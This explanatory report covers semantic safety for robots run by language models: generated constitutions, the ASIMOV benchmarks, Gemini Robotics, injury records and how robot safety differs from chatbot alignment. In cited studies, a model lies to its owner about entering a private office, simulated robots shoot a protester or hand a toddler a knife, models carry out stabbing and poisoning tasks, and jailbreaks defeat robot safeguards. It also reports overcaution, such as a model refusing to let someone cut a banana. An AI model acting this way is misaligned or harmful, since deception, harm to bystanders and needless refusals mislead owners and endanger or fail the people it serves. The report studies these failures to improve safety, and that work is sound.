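A model that can predict what happens when a cord snags may also recognise harms that involve no collision. Semantic safety means avoiding harm that depends on what things mean. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of such harm, including serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy and putting a soft toy on a hot stove.

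A collision filter would let a robot serve the peanuts, because the bowl hits nothing on its way to the table. A side-effect penalty would not stop it either, because the task was to put the bowl there. The same arm movement can also be sensible or unsafe depending on the context. A demolition robot may reasonably pick up a chainsaw to cut the leg off a table, but a robot butler clearing away dinner should not.

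### From written rules to generated ones

In 2009, roboticists who were asked about Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics said they could not program laws written in English. Large language models removed that obstacle. In 2024, Google's AutoRT system put a language model in control of robots and gave it a "robot constitution", a set of hand-written rules about safety and the limits of the robot's body. The model checked its own plans against these rules. The idea came from chatbot developers, who had already used written principles in training.

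Sermanet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, thought that people writing rules by hand would miss too many unusual situations. They generated the rules from data instead:

1. The software takes a frame from a video of everyday tasks, filmed by a mobile robot or by a person wearing a head camera.
2. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that handles both images and text, suggests a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot. An image generator edits the picture accordingly.
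3. Gemini invents several contexts for the new picture and writes good, neutral and bad instructions for each. It also writes rules against the bad ones, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
4. A language model goes through the rules one at a time. It adds a rule to the constitution only if the constitution does not already cover it and the rule creates no ethical conflict.
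5. For each rule, a language model looks for a situation in which following the rule would be wrong, then amends the rule to allow for it. Asimov's First Law, for example, could stop a robot surgeon from operating, so the amendment tells the robot to minimise harm. The software can repeat this step many times.
6. People review the constitution and edit it before use.

To use the constitution, a developer pastes it into the model's prompt and asks whether an instruction would violate it, so the model needs no retraining.

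### The ASIMOV benchmark

The same process also produced test questions. Sermanet and colleagues released them as the ASIMOV benchmark, which has three parts:

| Part | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal | Edited video frames, plus new photographs | Whether a recycling robot should ignore a watching child and crush the rubbish |
| Injury | Reports from US hospital emergency departments | Whether a school custodian should leave a wet hallway without warning signs |
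| Dilemmas | Cases from the amendment step, and science fiction | Whether an AI should take over the economy to make paper clips |

The injury reports come from a national system that covers about 100 hospitals. Gemini turned the 338,265 cases from 2023 into scenes told from the point of view of the injured person or someone nearby, and added actions that would make the injury more or less likely.

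People labelled only 1,140 of the collection's nearly 3 million instructions, and all 1,140 are in the evaluation set. Gemini wrote most of the questions and the rules, then answered the questions, so a hazard that it fails to identify could be missing from both the constitution and the test. The hospital reports provide a partial check because they describe real injuries. A six-rule constitution raised Gemini's score on the hospital questions from 89.7% to 94.7%, even though the constitutions came only from edited images. But the reports cover injuries from ordinary life, such as a cut from a vegetable slicer, and provide little evidence of how a robot might hurt someone by gripping too hard.

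### What the amendments improved

Sermanet and colleagues report that five rounds of amendment raised one generated constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%. Each figure is the average of the scores on two tests. In the normal test, the model judges each instruction as usual. In the adversarial test, the prompt tells the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey its constitution. The adversarial test measures how much the constitution guides the model when the model's own judgement is unreliable.

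| Constitution given to Gemini 1.5 Pro | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules, amended five times | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

In the normal test, Gemini's judgements were worse with the 32 original rules than with no constitution. With the amended rules, they were 3.1 percentage points better than with no constitution. The comparison is uneven because the model without a constitution was asked a vaguer question, whether the instruction was undesirable. Sermanet and colleagues also scored 339 constitutions on the same questions, so the highest score is probably partly due to luck.

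The improvement was much larger in the adversarial test. A model with bad values has little room to misread a specific rule, such as "do not leave the fenced area". But the test prompt includes an order to stay loyal to the constitution, and a model that someone had really tampered with might ignore that order.

Specific rules also make a constitution longer. The highest-scoring one had about 298,000 characters, which is slow for a model to process and far too long for most owners to check. A constitution with 32 rules and 12,545 characters averaged 82.3%, only two points lower.

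A constitution adds little accuracy when the model is behaving normally, but Sermanet and colleagues argue that it is still useful because people can read and edit it, so a factory and a hospital can have different rules. The small, fast models that run on robots may also know less about safety than large ones, so developers may not be able to rely on their common sense alone.

Rules can also make a model ignore common sense. In a live test over a video call, the model correctly objected to using a knife on a hand, but it also refused to let someone cut a banana because it considered the banana fragile. Such false alarms matter because dangerous instructions are rare. If one household instruction in 1,000 were dangerous, and the model judged both dangerous and harmless instructions correctly 98% of the time, it would refuse about 20 harmless instructions for each dangerous one it stopped.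 The owner might well turn the model off.

### Gemini Robotics and its layers

In March 2025, Google DeepMind introduced a family of robot models with semantic safety built in. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a vision-language-action (VLA) model based on Gemini 2.0. A companion model, Gemini Robotics-ER (for "embodied reasoning"), interprets scenes and makes plans. Robotics and Automation News reported that the ER model judged whether a task was safe in context and that developers could pair it with conventional safety-critical systems.

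Version 1.5 followed in September 2025. The ER model now split each request into steps and passed them to the VLA. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the VLA could apply movements learned on one robot to another, so the same model might control robots with very different strength and reach.

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* groups the company's safeguards into semantic, physical and operational layers and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a hazard causes an accident only if it gets through every slice. The comparison works best when the layers fail for different reasons. If the model that judges instructions and the model that detects people rely on the same camera, both will miss a child hidden from it.

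Version 1.5 could detect people entering the robot's working area and was designed to stop the robot when someone entered. Google DeepMind describes this feature as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

### ASIMOV-2.0 and the 2026 models

A robot also has to know what its own body can safely do. *ASIMOV-2.0*, published in 2025 by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, added questions about this. Its website, *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, gives the examples of a box too heavy for the robot to lift and hot coffee handed to a child. One part of the benchmark covers injuries, and another covers a particular robot's limits, such as force and reach. A third tests whether a model recognizes the danger in time when a safe scene in a generated video turns dangerous.

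According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing working robots, every major model tested broke more than 30% of the limits when it had to consider the robot's body, physics and images together. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Jindal and colleagues got better results by training models to reason explicitly about the limits in their instructions.

Google's next two ER models came out in April and July 2026. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a software company's blog post, transcribes the safety scores that Google published as a chart:

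| Model | Following safety instructions | Human proximity, at 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 (April) | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 (July) | 97.9% | 93.0% |

Although ER 1.6 was built for robots, it did far worse on both tests than two general-purpose models. If the proximity test used yes-or-no questions with an even split of answers, a model could score about 50% by guessing. ER 2 was the best of the four but still got 7% of the proximity cases wrong. Some of those errors may have been false alarms, and test cases may be harder than ordinary ones. Even so, 7% is far above the one missed person in ten million that PLd would allow in the earlier warehouse example.

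Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the model also halted a physical humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. They do not give the number of attempts.

Google introduced another benchmark with ER 2, called ASIMOV-Agentic, to test how safely the model directs a VLA. It measures whether the model refuses unsafe calls involving the VLA, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Neither launch post gives scores, which Google left to a separate safety report.

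Other results from the launch suggest why asking for help could be difficult. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 correctly identified which of five stages a task had reached in 57.4% of cases. A robot that misjudges its progress may not realise that it needs help. Utomo also reports that, when directing others through a task, ER 2 scored 74.0% with a human operator controlling the robot but only 60.0% with a real VLA. The operator could presumably make up for unclear instructions in a way the VLA could not, so a safe plan does not guarantee safe movements.

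*ARC* calls ASIMOV-Agentic "necessary but insufficient" because it tests a model, not the complete robot. ASIMOV-Agentic also does not establish what a particular robot is allowed to do at a particular site.

### Judgements that arrive too late

A model can take several seconds to reason about an instruction such as "serve the peanuts" without putting anyone at risk, because the robot has not yet moved. Stopping a moving robot for a person requires a faster response. Utomo notes that the streaming version of ER 2 accepts only one camera image per second. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.6 m between images.

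For the wheeled robot in the earlier stopping example, waiting up to a second for the next image would raise the required distance from 1.40 m to 4.00 m, not counting the model's processing time. A good score with people 1 m away would therefore not show that the robot could stop in time.

Timing also matters in ordinary chores. Hansen and Xu tested whether ER 2 could identify important moments in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It was off by 0.96 seconds on average. A robot that stopped pouring that late, at 50 ml a second, would pour nearly 50 ml too much hot coffee.

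Designers can reduce the problem by making the robot keep further away as its latest judgement gets older. They can also leave the fast decisions to a laser scanner or a safety filter, and use the language model only for questions about meaning.

### Correct answers and unsafe actions

Most ASIMOV questions describe or show a scene and ask for a judgement. A model that answers them well may still act badly when it has to work out what is in the scene for itself. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models both ways in six everyday scenarios. The models almost always responded safely when the situations were described in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot. In the simulation, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs.

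In another scenario, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs, even though it knew or suspected that it had. An owner who relied on the robot's account would be misled. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the figures do not estimate how often such failures would happen in real homes.

Telling a model to be careful may not be enough either. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI agents that control robots, cites a study in which agents told to avoid obstacles still displaced them in most episodes. The agents treated finishing the task as their only goal.

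Models have also carried out obviously dangerous instructions. In September 2026, a group called Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test that gave five hazardous tasks to three models controlling real two-armed robots. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. If Robocurve divided the trials evenly, that model refused that task every time, and the other combinations of model and task produced two refusals in 280 trials. A trial without a refusal did not necessarily end in harm, since the robot could also fail through clumsiness, but that protection disappears as robots improve.

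*LEASH* (2026) tested six frontier models as robot controllers and found harm rates from 9.06% to 76.92%. It proposes a separate safety layer with three checkpoints, which developers can add to almost any model. The planner and all three checkpoints use the same safety policy, so a hazard the policy doesn't cover could get past all of them.

Researchers have also gotten robots run by language models, including commercial robots, to accept harmful commands. Sermanet and colleagues proposed a separate "safety brain" to check what the main model sends to the robot's body. They did not build the full system, but they tested the check on seven harmful driving commands. The model caught five without a constitution, and the best versions caught all seven.

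In November 2026, Google released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a benchmark for jailbreak resistance in robotics. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) gives a resistance rate of 99.5% for Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model. Even at this high rate, an attacker who keeps trying may succeed. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be about 63%.

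### When the danger comes after the instruction

Judging an instruction only when it arrives misses dangers that appear later. "Make some tea" is harmless until a toddler walks up to the kettle. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) argues that many safeguards handle such cases badly because they can only block an action or abandon the task. A robot that abandons the tea may leave a kettle of boiling water within the child's reach. It needs to move the kettle out of reach first, and perhaps then finish making the tea.

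For this reason, *EmbodiSafety* (2026) treats accept-or-refuse questions as not enough. Its own test includes choosing whether to recover alone or hand control to a person. The better choice depends partly on whether anyone is available. NEO's operators, for example, are available by booking.

Intervening can also cause harm. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) tested models controlling a simulated robot that had several tools, including a gun. The models' only instruction was to deliver a package. In one scene, a protester blocked the warehouse entrance, and GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs before continuing the delivery. In another, a man was beating a worker, and Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in 20 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. Few employers would arm a delivery robot, but a safety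 check that looked only at the instruction would have found nothing to refuse.

The second scene is also harder to judge than the first. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm, so it gives no clear answer when a robot could protect one person by hurting another. People disagree about such cases too, which supports Sermanet and colleagues' view that constitutions need to fit local laws and values.

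### Which working robots use these models

Some commercial robots already run language models or VLAs, including those at a laundry business that uses Physical Intelligence's models. However, a VLA that can fold a shirt does not necessarily judge whether an instruction is safe, and no public document shows a robot in commercial use that depends on a model for that judgement. 1X bans its NEO robot from picking up hot or sharp things and might use a model to enforce this, but it has not publicly explained how the ban works.

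Google's models have reached the real-robot trial grade. Any developer can use ER 2 through Google's online service, but in July only early-access partners could use the VLAs. According to Utomo, Apptronik's Apollo 2, the humanoid in Google's demonstrations, is a platform for collecting data, not the version Apptronik intends to sell. Boston Dynamics does sell its four-legged Spot, but Spot fetched popcorn under ER 2's direction as a demonstration.

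The closest case to paid work is a factory pilot with Mercedes-Benz. Google reported it in November 2026, when *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the newest VLA. EconoTimes reports a 96% success rate for picking and packing parts, work in which a robot seldom has to decide whether an instruction is harmful.

*Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's official documentation for the model, tells users to exercise discretion before using it commercially or in public. It forbids safety-critical uses, including those where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. Read literally, that would rule out using the model in a robot that hands people hot coffee.

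## What the accident record can show

Engineers design safety-rated stops and light bodies to prevent injuries, so one way to judge them is to count the injuries that still happen. But most available counts cover older industrial robots, and humanoids have not been in use long enough for anyone to know how often they injure people.

### The 1979 Ford death

Histories of robot safety usually begin with Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford factory in Michigan. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) reports that the automated inventory system developed a problem on 25 January 1979, and Williams climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand. The arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle, which was still running, crushed him from behind, and nobody found his body for half an hour.

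The modern rules followed soon afterwards. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) dates the US standard for industrial robots, R15.06, to 1982. But it is unclear how widely safety officials knew of the Ford case. In 1984 a robot killed a die-casting worker. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US agency for workplace-safety research, investigated and described the death in *Occupational Fatality* (1985) as the country's first documented robot death. Either NIOSH had not heard about Williams or it did not class the Ford machine as a robot.

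Like other early victims, Williams had entered the machine's area because something had gone wrong. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, climbed over a safety fence to repair a robot arm. Opening the fence instead would have cut the power. The die-casting worker crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor.

### Deaths and injuries in official data

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each description. He confirmed 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power struck or crushed the victim. At least 24 of the 41 victims (58.5%) died during maintenance, often while clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

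Ten descriptions (24.4%) mention a robot cell, cage or light curtain. The share of people who died inside a fence could be higher or lower, because a short description might omit the fence or mention one that the victim never crossed.

Even the total is uncertain. According to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*, NIOSH researchers had earlier counted 61 deaths from 1992 to 2015, about 50% more than Layne found over a longer period. Layne thinks his search probably missed some cases because the census had no separate code for robots.

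Injuries are far more common than deaths. Suresh and colleagues found 1,076 robot-related compensation claims in Ohio from 2001 to 2020. About 85% involved medical treatment and no more than seven days off work. Six left someone permanently unable to work, and one involved a death. Nearly a third of the claims came from overexertion, slips, trips or falls, so a back strain from loading parts beside a robot could count as robot-related even if the robot never touched the worker.

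The Ohio data are also incomplete on fences. The robot was caged in 150 claims and uncaged in 336, and the other 590 descriptions were unclear on this point. Uncaged robots account for 69% of the claims where this is known. To work out how much a cage reduces the risk, we would also need to know how many caged and uncaged robots were in use and for how long.

Annual claims fell by 51% over the 20 years, which Suresh and colleagues think may partly reflect better safety standards. The injury rate across US private industry also roughly halved over that period, so other improvements may explain some of the fall. But the number of robots grew, so annual claims per robot fell even more. Deaths in Layne's data stayed at seven to nine in each period of five or six years.

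### How many cases involved a learned policy

Neither study recorded whether a learned policy controlled the robot, so the number of such cases is unknown. It is probably small, because Layne judged that most of the deaths involved traditional industrial robots. His data end in 2017 and the Ohio data in 2020, before Digit or Vulcan began the warehouse work described earlier.

A separate code for robots, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has considered, would make cases easier to find but would not answer this question. Investigators would also have to record which software was in control, whether it had changed recently, and whether the safety function detected the person. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* notes that injury databases lack details even on how robot accidents happened.

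The older deaths are still relevant to learning robots, because people will have to clear jams and clean sensors on those too. Workers will still need to cut the power before reaching into a machine, even if its policy was trained to avoid people. Staff may enter a robot's area less often if it learns to recover from its own mistakes, but more often if it drops ten items an hour, as Vulcan did in its trial.

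### The dispute over Amazon's warehouses

The best-known argument about robots and injuries concerns Amazon, mostly strain and pace rather than collisions. In 2020 Reveal, a US investigative newsroom, published an analysis of internal injury records from 150 Amazon warehouses. From 2016 to 2019, the rate of serious injuries was more than 50% higher in warehouses with robots than in those without.

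Amazon says that robots make its warehouses safer. It reported that in 2022 its robotic sites had 15% fewer recordable injuries per hour worked than its other sites, and 18% fewer injuries that kept someone off work.

Both sets of figures could be correct, because they cover different years and count different injuries. Reveal counted an injury as serious if the worker needed time off or lighter duties. A packer who moves to lighter duties with a sore wrist is counted in Reveal's figure and Amazon's first figure, but not in Amazon's second. Robotic and conventional warehouses also tend to handle different goods, so a simple comparison cannot isolate the effect of the robots.

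Amazon's drive units bring shelves to workers, so they no longer walk miles to find items but repeat the same movements much faster. Reveal reported that targets rose from about 100 items an hour to as many as 400. A later study by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran found that robotic warehouses had about 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more of the less severe kind. This may be because robots take over some dangerous work and leave people with more repetitive work.

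A US Senate committee report in December 2024 also blamed the pace of work, citing Amazon's own internal studies. Amazon said the report was factually wrong. Whoever is right, a better safety-rated stop would not prevent a strained shoulder at a picking station, though lower targets, more breaks or a better-designed station might. Injury totals from robotic warehouses are therefore poor evidence about whether the robots move safely near people.

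### The lawsuit against Figure

The public evidence on humanoids is mostly allegations. There appears to be no well-documented case of a humanoid injuring someone in 2026, but no official count lists humanoids separately, and companies do not have to publish near misses.

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

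Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* summarises Gruendel's main allegations. Gruendel says he ran impact tests on the Figure 02 robot, measured blows at 20 times the threshold of pain, and estimated the force at more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult's skull. He also says a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash about 6 mm deep in the steel door. He further alleges that the chief engineer had a safety feature removed because he disliked how it looked. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* adds that, according to the complaint, a robot came within two feet (60 cm) of kicking someone in the head.

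Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel says that Figure attributed his dismissal at the time to a change in business direction, and that he had received a raise and a good review only weeks earlier. As of early December 2026, no claim in the case had been tested at trial, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

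A verdict might not settle whether the robots were dangerous. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's note on the case, explains that one of the California laws protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation. Another presumes retaliation if the dismissal comes within 90 days of a complaint, unless the employer can show otherwise. Gruendel could therefore win without proving his force estimates, and Figure could win by proving that it dismissed him for poor performance. The test data, if made public, would be more informative than the verdict.

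The complaint also alleges that Figure had no formal system for reporting incidents and near misses. If that is true, a lack of recorded incidents at the company would be little evidence of safety, because incidents could have gone unrecorded.

### What 65,000 hours can establish

By September 2026, Agility's Digit robots had logged more than 65,000 hours of operation, according to Claims Journal. The article does not state that those hours were free of dangerous failures, but suppose they were. If such failures happen at random at an average rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is

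P(0) = e^(−rn)

The chance of seeing no failures in n hours, at a rate of r per hour, falls to 5% when rn = ln 20, or about 3. With no failures in n hours, we can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. For Digit, that bound is 3/65,000, or about one failure in 22,000 hours. A single failure would have weakened it to about one in 14,000 hours.

The table shows how long a fleet of 500 robots, each working 20 hours a day, would need to establish various rates without a single failure, including the two limits of performance level d (PLd):

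| Rate to show | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 500 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 22,000 hours | 65,000 | 1 week |
| Below 1 in 1 million hours (upper limit of PLd) | 3 million | 10 months |
| Below 1 in 10 million hours (lower limit of PLd) | 30 million | 8 years |
| Below 1 in 57 million hours | 171 million | 47 years |

The last row covers deaths rather than failures. US workers suffer roughly 3.5 fatal injuries a year per 100,000 full-time jobs, or about one per 57 million hours of work. To show from experience alone that its robots kill people less often than that, a company would need to run this fleet for nearly 50 years.

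A safety function's failure rate measures something different from an injury rate, since a stop can break when nobody is near, and a robot can injure someone even when its stop works. A broken stop may also go unnoticed until somebody tests or needs it, so accident-free hours may include hours when the stop was broken.

Agility kept the earlier Digits behind barriers, so their hours show little about how the robot behaves with people beside it. Digit 5, which is meant to work without barriers, has new legs and sensors, so Agility cannot simply add the old hours to the new model's total. A major software update raises the same problem, and developers of learning robots may retrain a policy many times before it has run for three million hours.

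### Why engineers also argue from structure

Because experience accumulates slowly, engineers calculate the reliability of a safety function from its parts and how they are connected. Suppose a stop has two separate channels, either of which can cut the power, and each fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours. Showing that rate for one channel takes 300,000 failure-free hours, which a laboratory can get by running 100 copies for about four months.

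If the robot tests both channels every 20 hours and does not run when either has failed, the stop fails only if both channels fail between two tests. The chance that a given channel fails in that time is 20/100,000, or 1 in 5,000, so the chance that both do is 1 in 25 million. The stop would then fail once in 500 million hours, which is too rare for any robot fleet to confirm by experience.

The calculation assumes the two failures are unrelated. If 2% of failures disable both channels together, for example through a power surge or a shared design error, the stop fails about once in 5 million hours. This is a hundred times as often, though still within PLd. Engineers therefore put much of their effort into keeping the channels different and physically separate.

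The method suits relays better than neural networks, because copies of the same person detector tend to make the same mistakes. A laboratory test also reveals less about a detector than about a relay, which behaves much the same on a bench as in a warehouse. Developers therefore need more evidence from real sites for learned components, but this evidence takes the longest to collect.

Experience can also reveal hazards that nobody included in the calculation. In the 1984 die-casting death, the worker was crushed between the back of the robot and a fixed pole. NIOSH found that he and his colleagues did not seem to have recognised the danger of that gap, and that the safety rail was probably better at stopping people who wandered in than people who meant to enter. A reliability figure for the robot's stop circuit would not have revealed either problem.

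## Where robot safety and language-model alignment diverged

In 2016, a well-known example of an AI safety problem involved a cleaning robot. Yet alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, now seems to have little in common with the laser scanners and padded arms used in robot safety. As part of alignment, chatbot makers train a language model to behave well, test it and publish the results. They rarely calculate a failure rate from the parts of a system.

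Each part of a common explanation for why the two fields diverged is only partly right. According to this explanation, they began together, but robot makers put protection outside the learned policy while AI companies put it inside the model, because they faced different hazards and had to offer different kinds of proof.

### Who moved from robots to language models

In 2017, a year after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Amodei and other colleagues used human feedback to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. People chose the better of two short clips. A second network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), later became a standard way to train chatbots.

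OpenAI used RLHF for InstructGPT (2022), a forerunner of ChatGPT. That year Anthropic, which Amodei and Olah helped found, published Constitutional AI, a method of training a model with written principles. The table lists these projects, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and Google's Gemini Robotics 2 (2026) alongside earlier work by some of the same people. The names of the people who worked on Gemini Robotics 2 come from the contributor list in Parada's announcement.

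| Person | Earlier work | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei and Chris Olah | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Constitutional AI |
| Joshua Achiam | Constrained Policy Optimization, Safety Gym | GPT-4 |
| Jan Leike | *AI Safety Gridworlds* | InstructGPT |
| Carroll Wainwright | SafeLife | InstructGPT |
| Brijen Thananjeyan | Recovery RL | Gemini Robotics 2 |
| Kanishka Rao | Google's waste-sorting robots | Gemini Robotics 2 |

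Of these seven researchers, only Thananjeyan and Rao had trained physical robots in the work listed here, and both stayed in robotics. Those who moved to language models had written about imaginary robots or trained simulated ones, so their leaving did little to weaken protection for people near real machines. This sample of seven, drawn from well-known papers, can't show how the whole field moved.

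### OpenAI closed its robotics team twice

Writers often cite OpenAI's history as evidence of the split. *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026) reports that one of the company's goals in 2016 was a robot that could do basic housework. Its best-known robotics result was Dactyl, a robot hand trained in simulation, which learned to turn a block in 2018 and to manipulate a Rubik's cube in 2019. Researchers tested it by putting a glove on the hand, tying some of its fingers together and prodding it with a toy giraffe.

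OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2020, and the news came out the following year. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, co-founder Wojciech Zaremba explains that the company could make huge progress wherever it had plenty of data, and that robotics did not have enough. He did not cite safety, and Dactyl was a dexterity project, so the closure is weak evidence that safety researchers had turned away from robots, although it left those at OpenAI with fewer machines to test their ideas on.

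OpenAI later returned to robotics. *OpenAI Revives Robotics Projects Following 2021 Shutdown* (Wodecki, 2024) reported that the company was hiring engineers to train models for its partners' robots. One partner, Figure, ended the arrangement in February 2025. A stand-alone division called OpenAI Robotics then lasted 166 days, by 宋's count, before OpenAI broke it up in November 2026.

Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reports that the team's researchers joined OpenAI's main research team and its hardware staff joined the applied group. At the start of the year, OpenAI expected video-generating models to be the best route to capable robots. It now thinks that general models such as GPT-6 Astra can control robots directly, and says the change is meant to speed up the work. Cost may also have played a part, since the company reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion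 in the latest quarter. The 2026 closure put robotics and language models in the same team, after the 2020 closure had separated them.

### Protection outside the policy and inside the model

Robot developers rely heavily on protection outside the policy. *Gemini Robotics* states that, depending on the hardware and setting, a VLA needs to work with separate low-level safety controllers. For a smaller VLA that runs on the robot, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) recommends a model that evaluates meaning, controllers that limit movement and force, and functional safety in the hardware.

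But Google also builds safety into its robot models. They are based on Gemini, so they inherit its training against hate speech, bad medical advice and other harmful content. The robot models can also point at things in a picture, which creates a new way to express prejudice. Google trained Gemini Robotics-ER to refuse requests to point that invited a biased judgement the picture could not support. After this training, it refused 96% of such requests, up from 20%.

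Chatbot makers put some protection outside the model. Meta's Llama Guard is a separate model that classifies users' messages and the chatbot's replies. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers can halt a reply partway through. Both work much like safety filters on a robot. The 2026 survey *Towards Agentic Robots* lists similar checks for robots alongside constitutions and safety training. One such check, Safety Chip, compares proposed actions with rules about which actions are allowed and when, blocks violations and prompts the model to try again.

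A more important difference is how much interpretation the outside check requires. A laser scanner can stop a robot based on distance alone, without identifying what is in front of it. Text has no comparable measurement. A paragraph about poison might come from a detective novel or from someone planning a murder, so the check needs another learned model, which may make the same mistakes as the first. AI companies therefore gain less from outside protection than robot makers do, and have more reason to train the model itself to be safe. Robot makers face the same difficulty when the danger depends on meaning, as with peanuts and allergies.

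### Energy, misuse and time to react

A robot can do harm simply by moving, whereas a chatbot does harm by persuading someone of something false, helping a criminal or pursuing a goal that nobody intended. Robots also leave less time for safety checks. A company can delay a chatbot's reply for a second while a classifier checks it, but a robot hand moving at 1 m/s travels a metre in that time.

Robot safety and language-model alignment differ most in how much they have to deal with malicious users. Safety engineers mostly plan for random part failures and foreseeable mistakes, whereas people who attack chatbots search for wording that gets past the safeguards and then share it. A one-in-a-million failure rate is reassuring for a relay, but much less so for a chatbot if someone can find the input that fails and use it repeatedly.

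Robots that take spoken instructions face both kinds of hazard. Lindahl (2025) describes a study in which researchers tested language models for robots in everyday settings, such as helping an older person at home, and every model failed. The tests included harmful requests, which the researchers based partly on FBI reports of technology-based abuse, including stalking.

RoboHarm, the test of hazardous orders on real robot arms, shows how far a language model's safety training carries over. 爱范儿's *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026) gives the results by model, with 20 trials of each of the five tasks:

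| Model | Type | Refusals in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | General-purpose | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | General-purpose | 2 |
| MolmoAct2 | VLA | 0 |

All of Fable's refusals were on a single task. MolmoAct2 refused nothing but completed only 6% of its trials, compared with 34% for Fable. Its failures prevented more harm than Fable's refusals did. One task, stabbing a baby doll, is a debatable test because a doll cannot be hurt. Another, heating a can of compressed air on a stove, is dangerous regardless of how the model interprets it.

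### Failure rates and system cards

Makers of industrial robots can cite published standards, outside certifiers and calculated failure rates. AI companies mostly offer evaluations, which are tests of a model's behaviour, and report them in system cards or model cards published with each release. Many also have safety frameworks that describe what they will do if a model becomes dangerous enough.

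A robot built on a general model needs evidence of both physical safety and alignment. The model card for Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 reports success rates on unfamiliar robots. It notes that Google tracked collisions but does not give the rate, and it excludes mobile robots from its scope. Another model card (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 and the general-purpose Gemini 3.5 Flash comply about equally well with the company's rules on harmful content. Neither card could replace a safety assessment of the finished robot.

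A chatbot's rate of harmful replies in testing is hard to compare with a safety-rated stop's failure rate per hour. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful replies to 2% of the prompts that testers wrote to provoke it. If one prompt in 10,000 in ordinary use is that provocative, the chatbot will give one harmful reply per 500,000 prompts. But the share of provocative prompts depends on who uses the chatbot, and a single determined attacker can change it. Engineers can estimate an hourly failure rate for a safety-rated stop partly because they can assume more about how people will use the machine.

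Some researchers want to bring the two kinds of proof closer together. The team in Lindahl's article calls for independent safety certification, as in aviation or medicine, for robots run by language models.

### Safe RLHF: a limit on harmful replies

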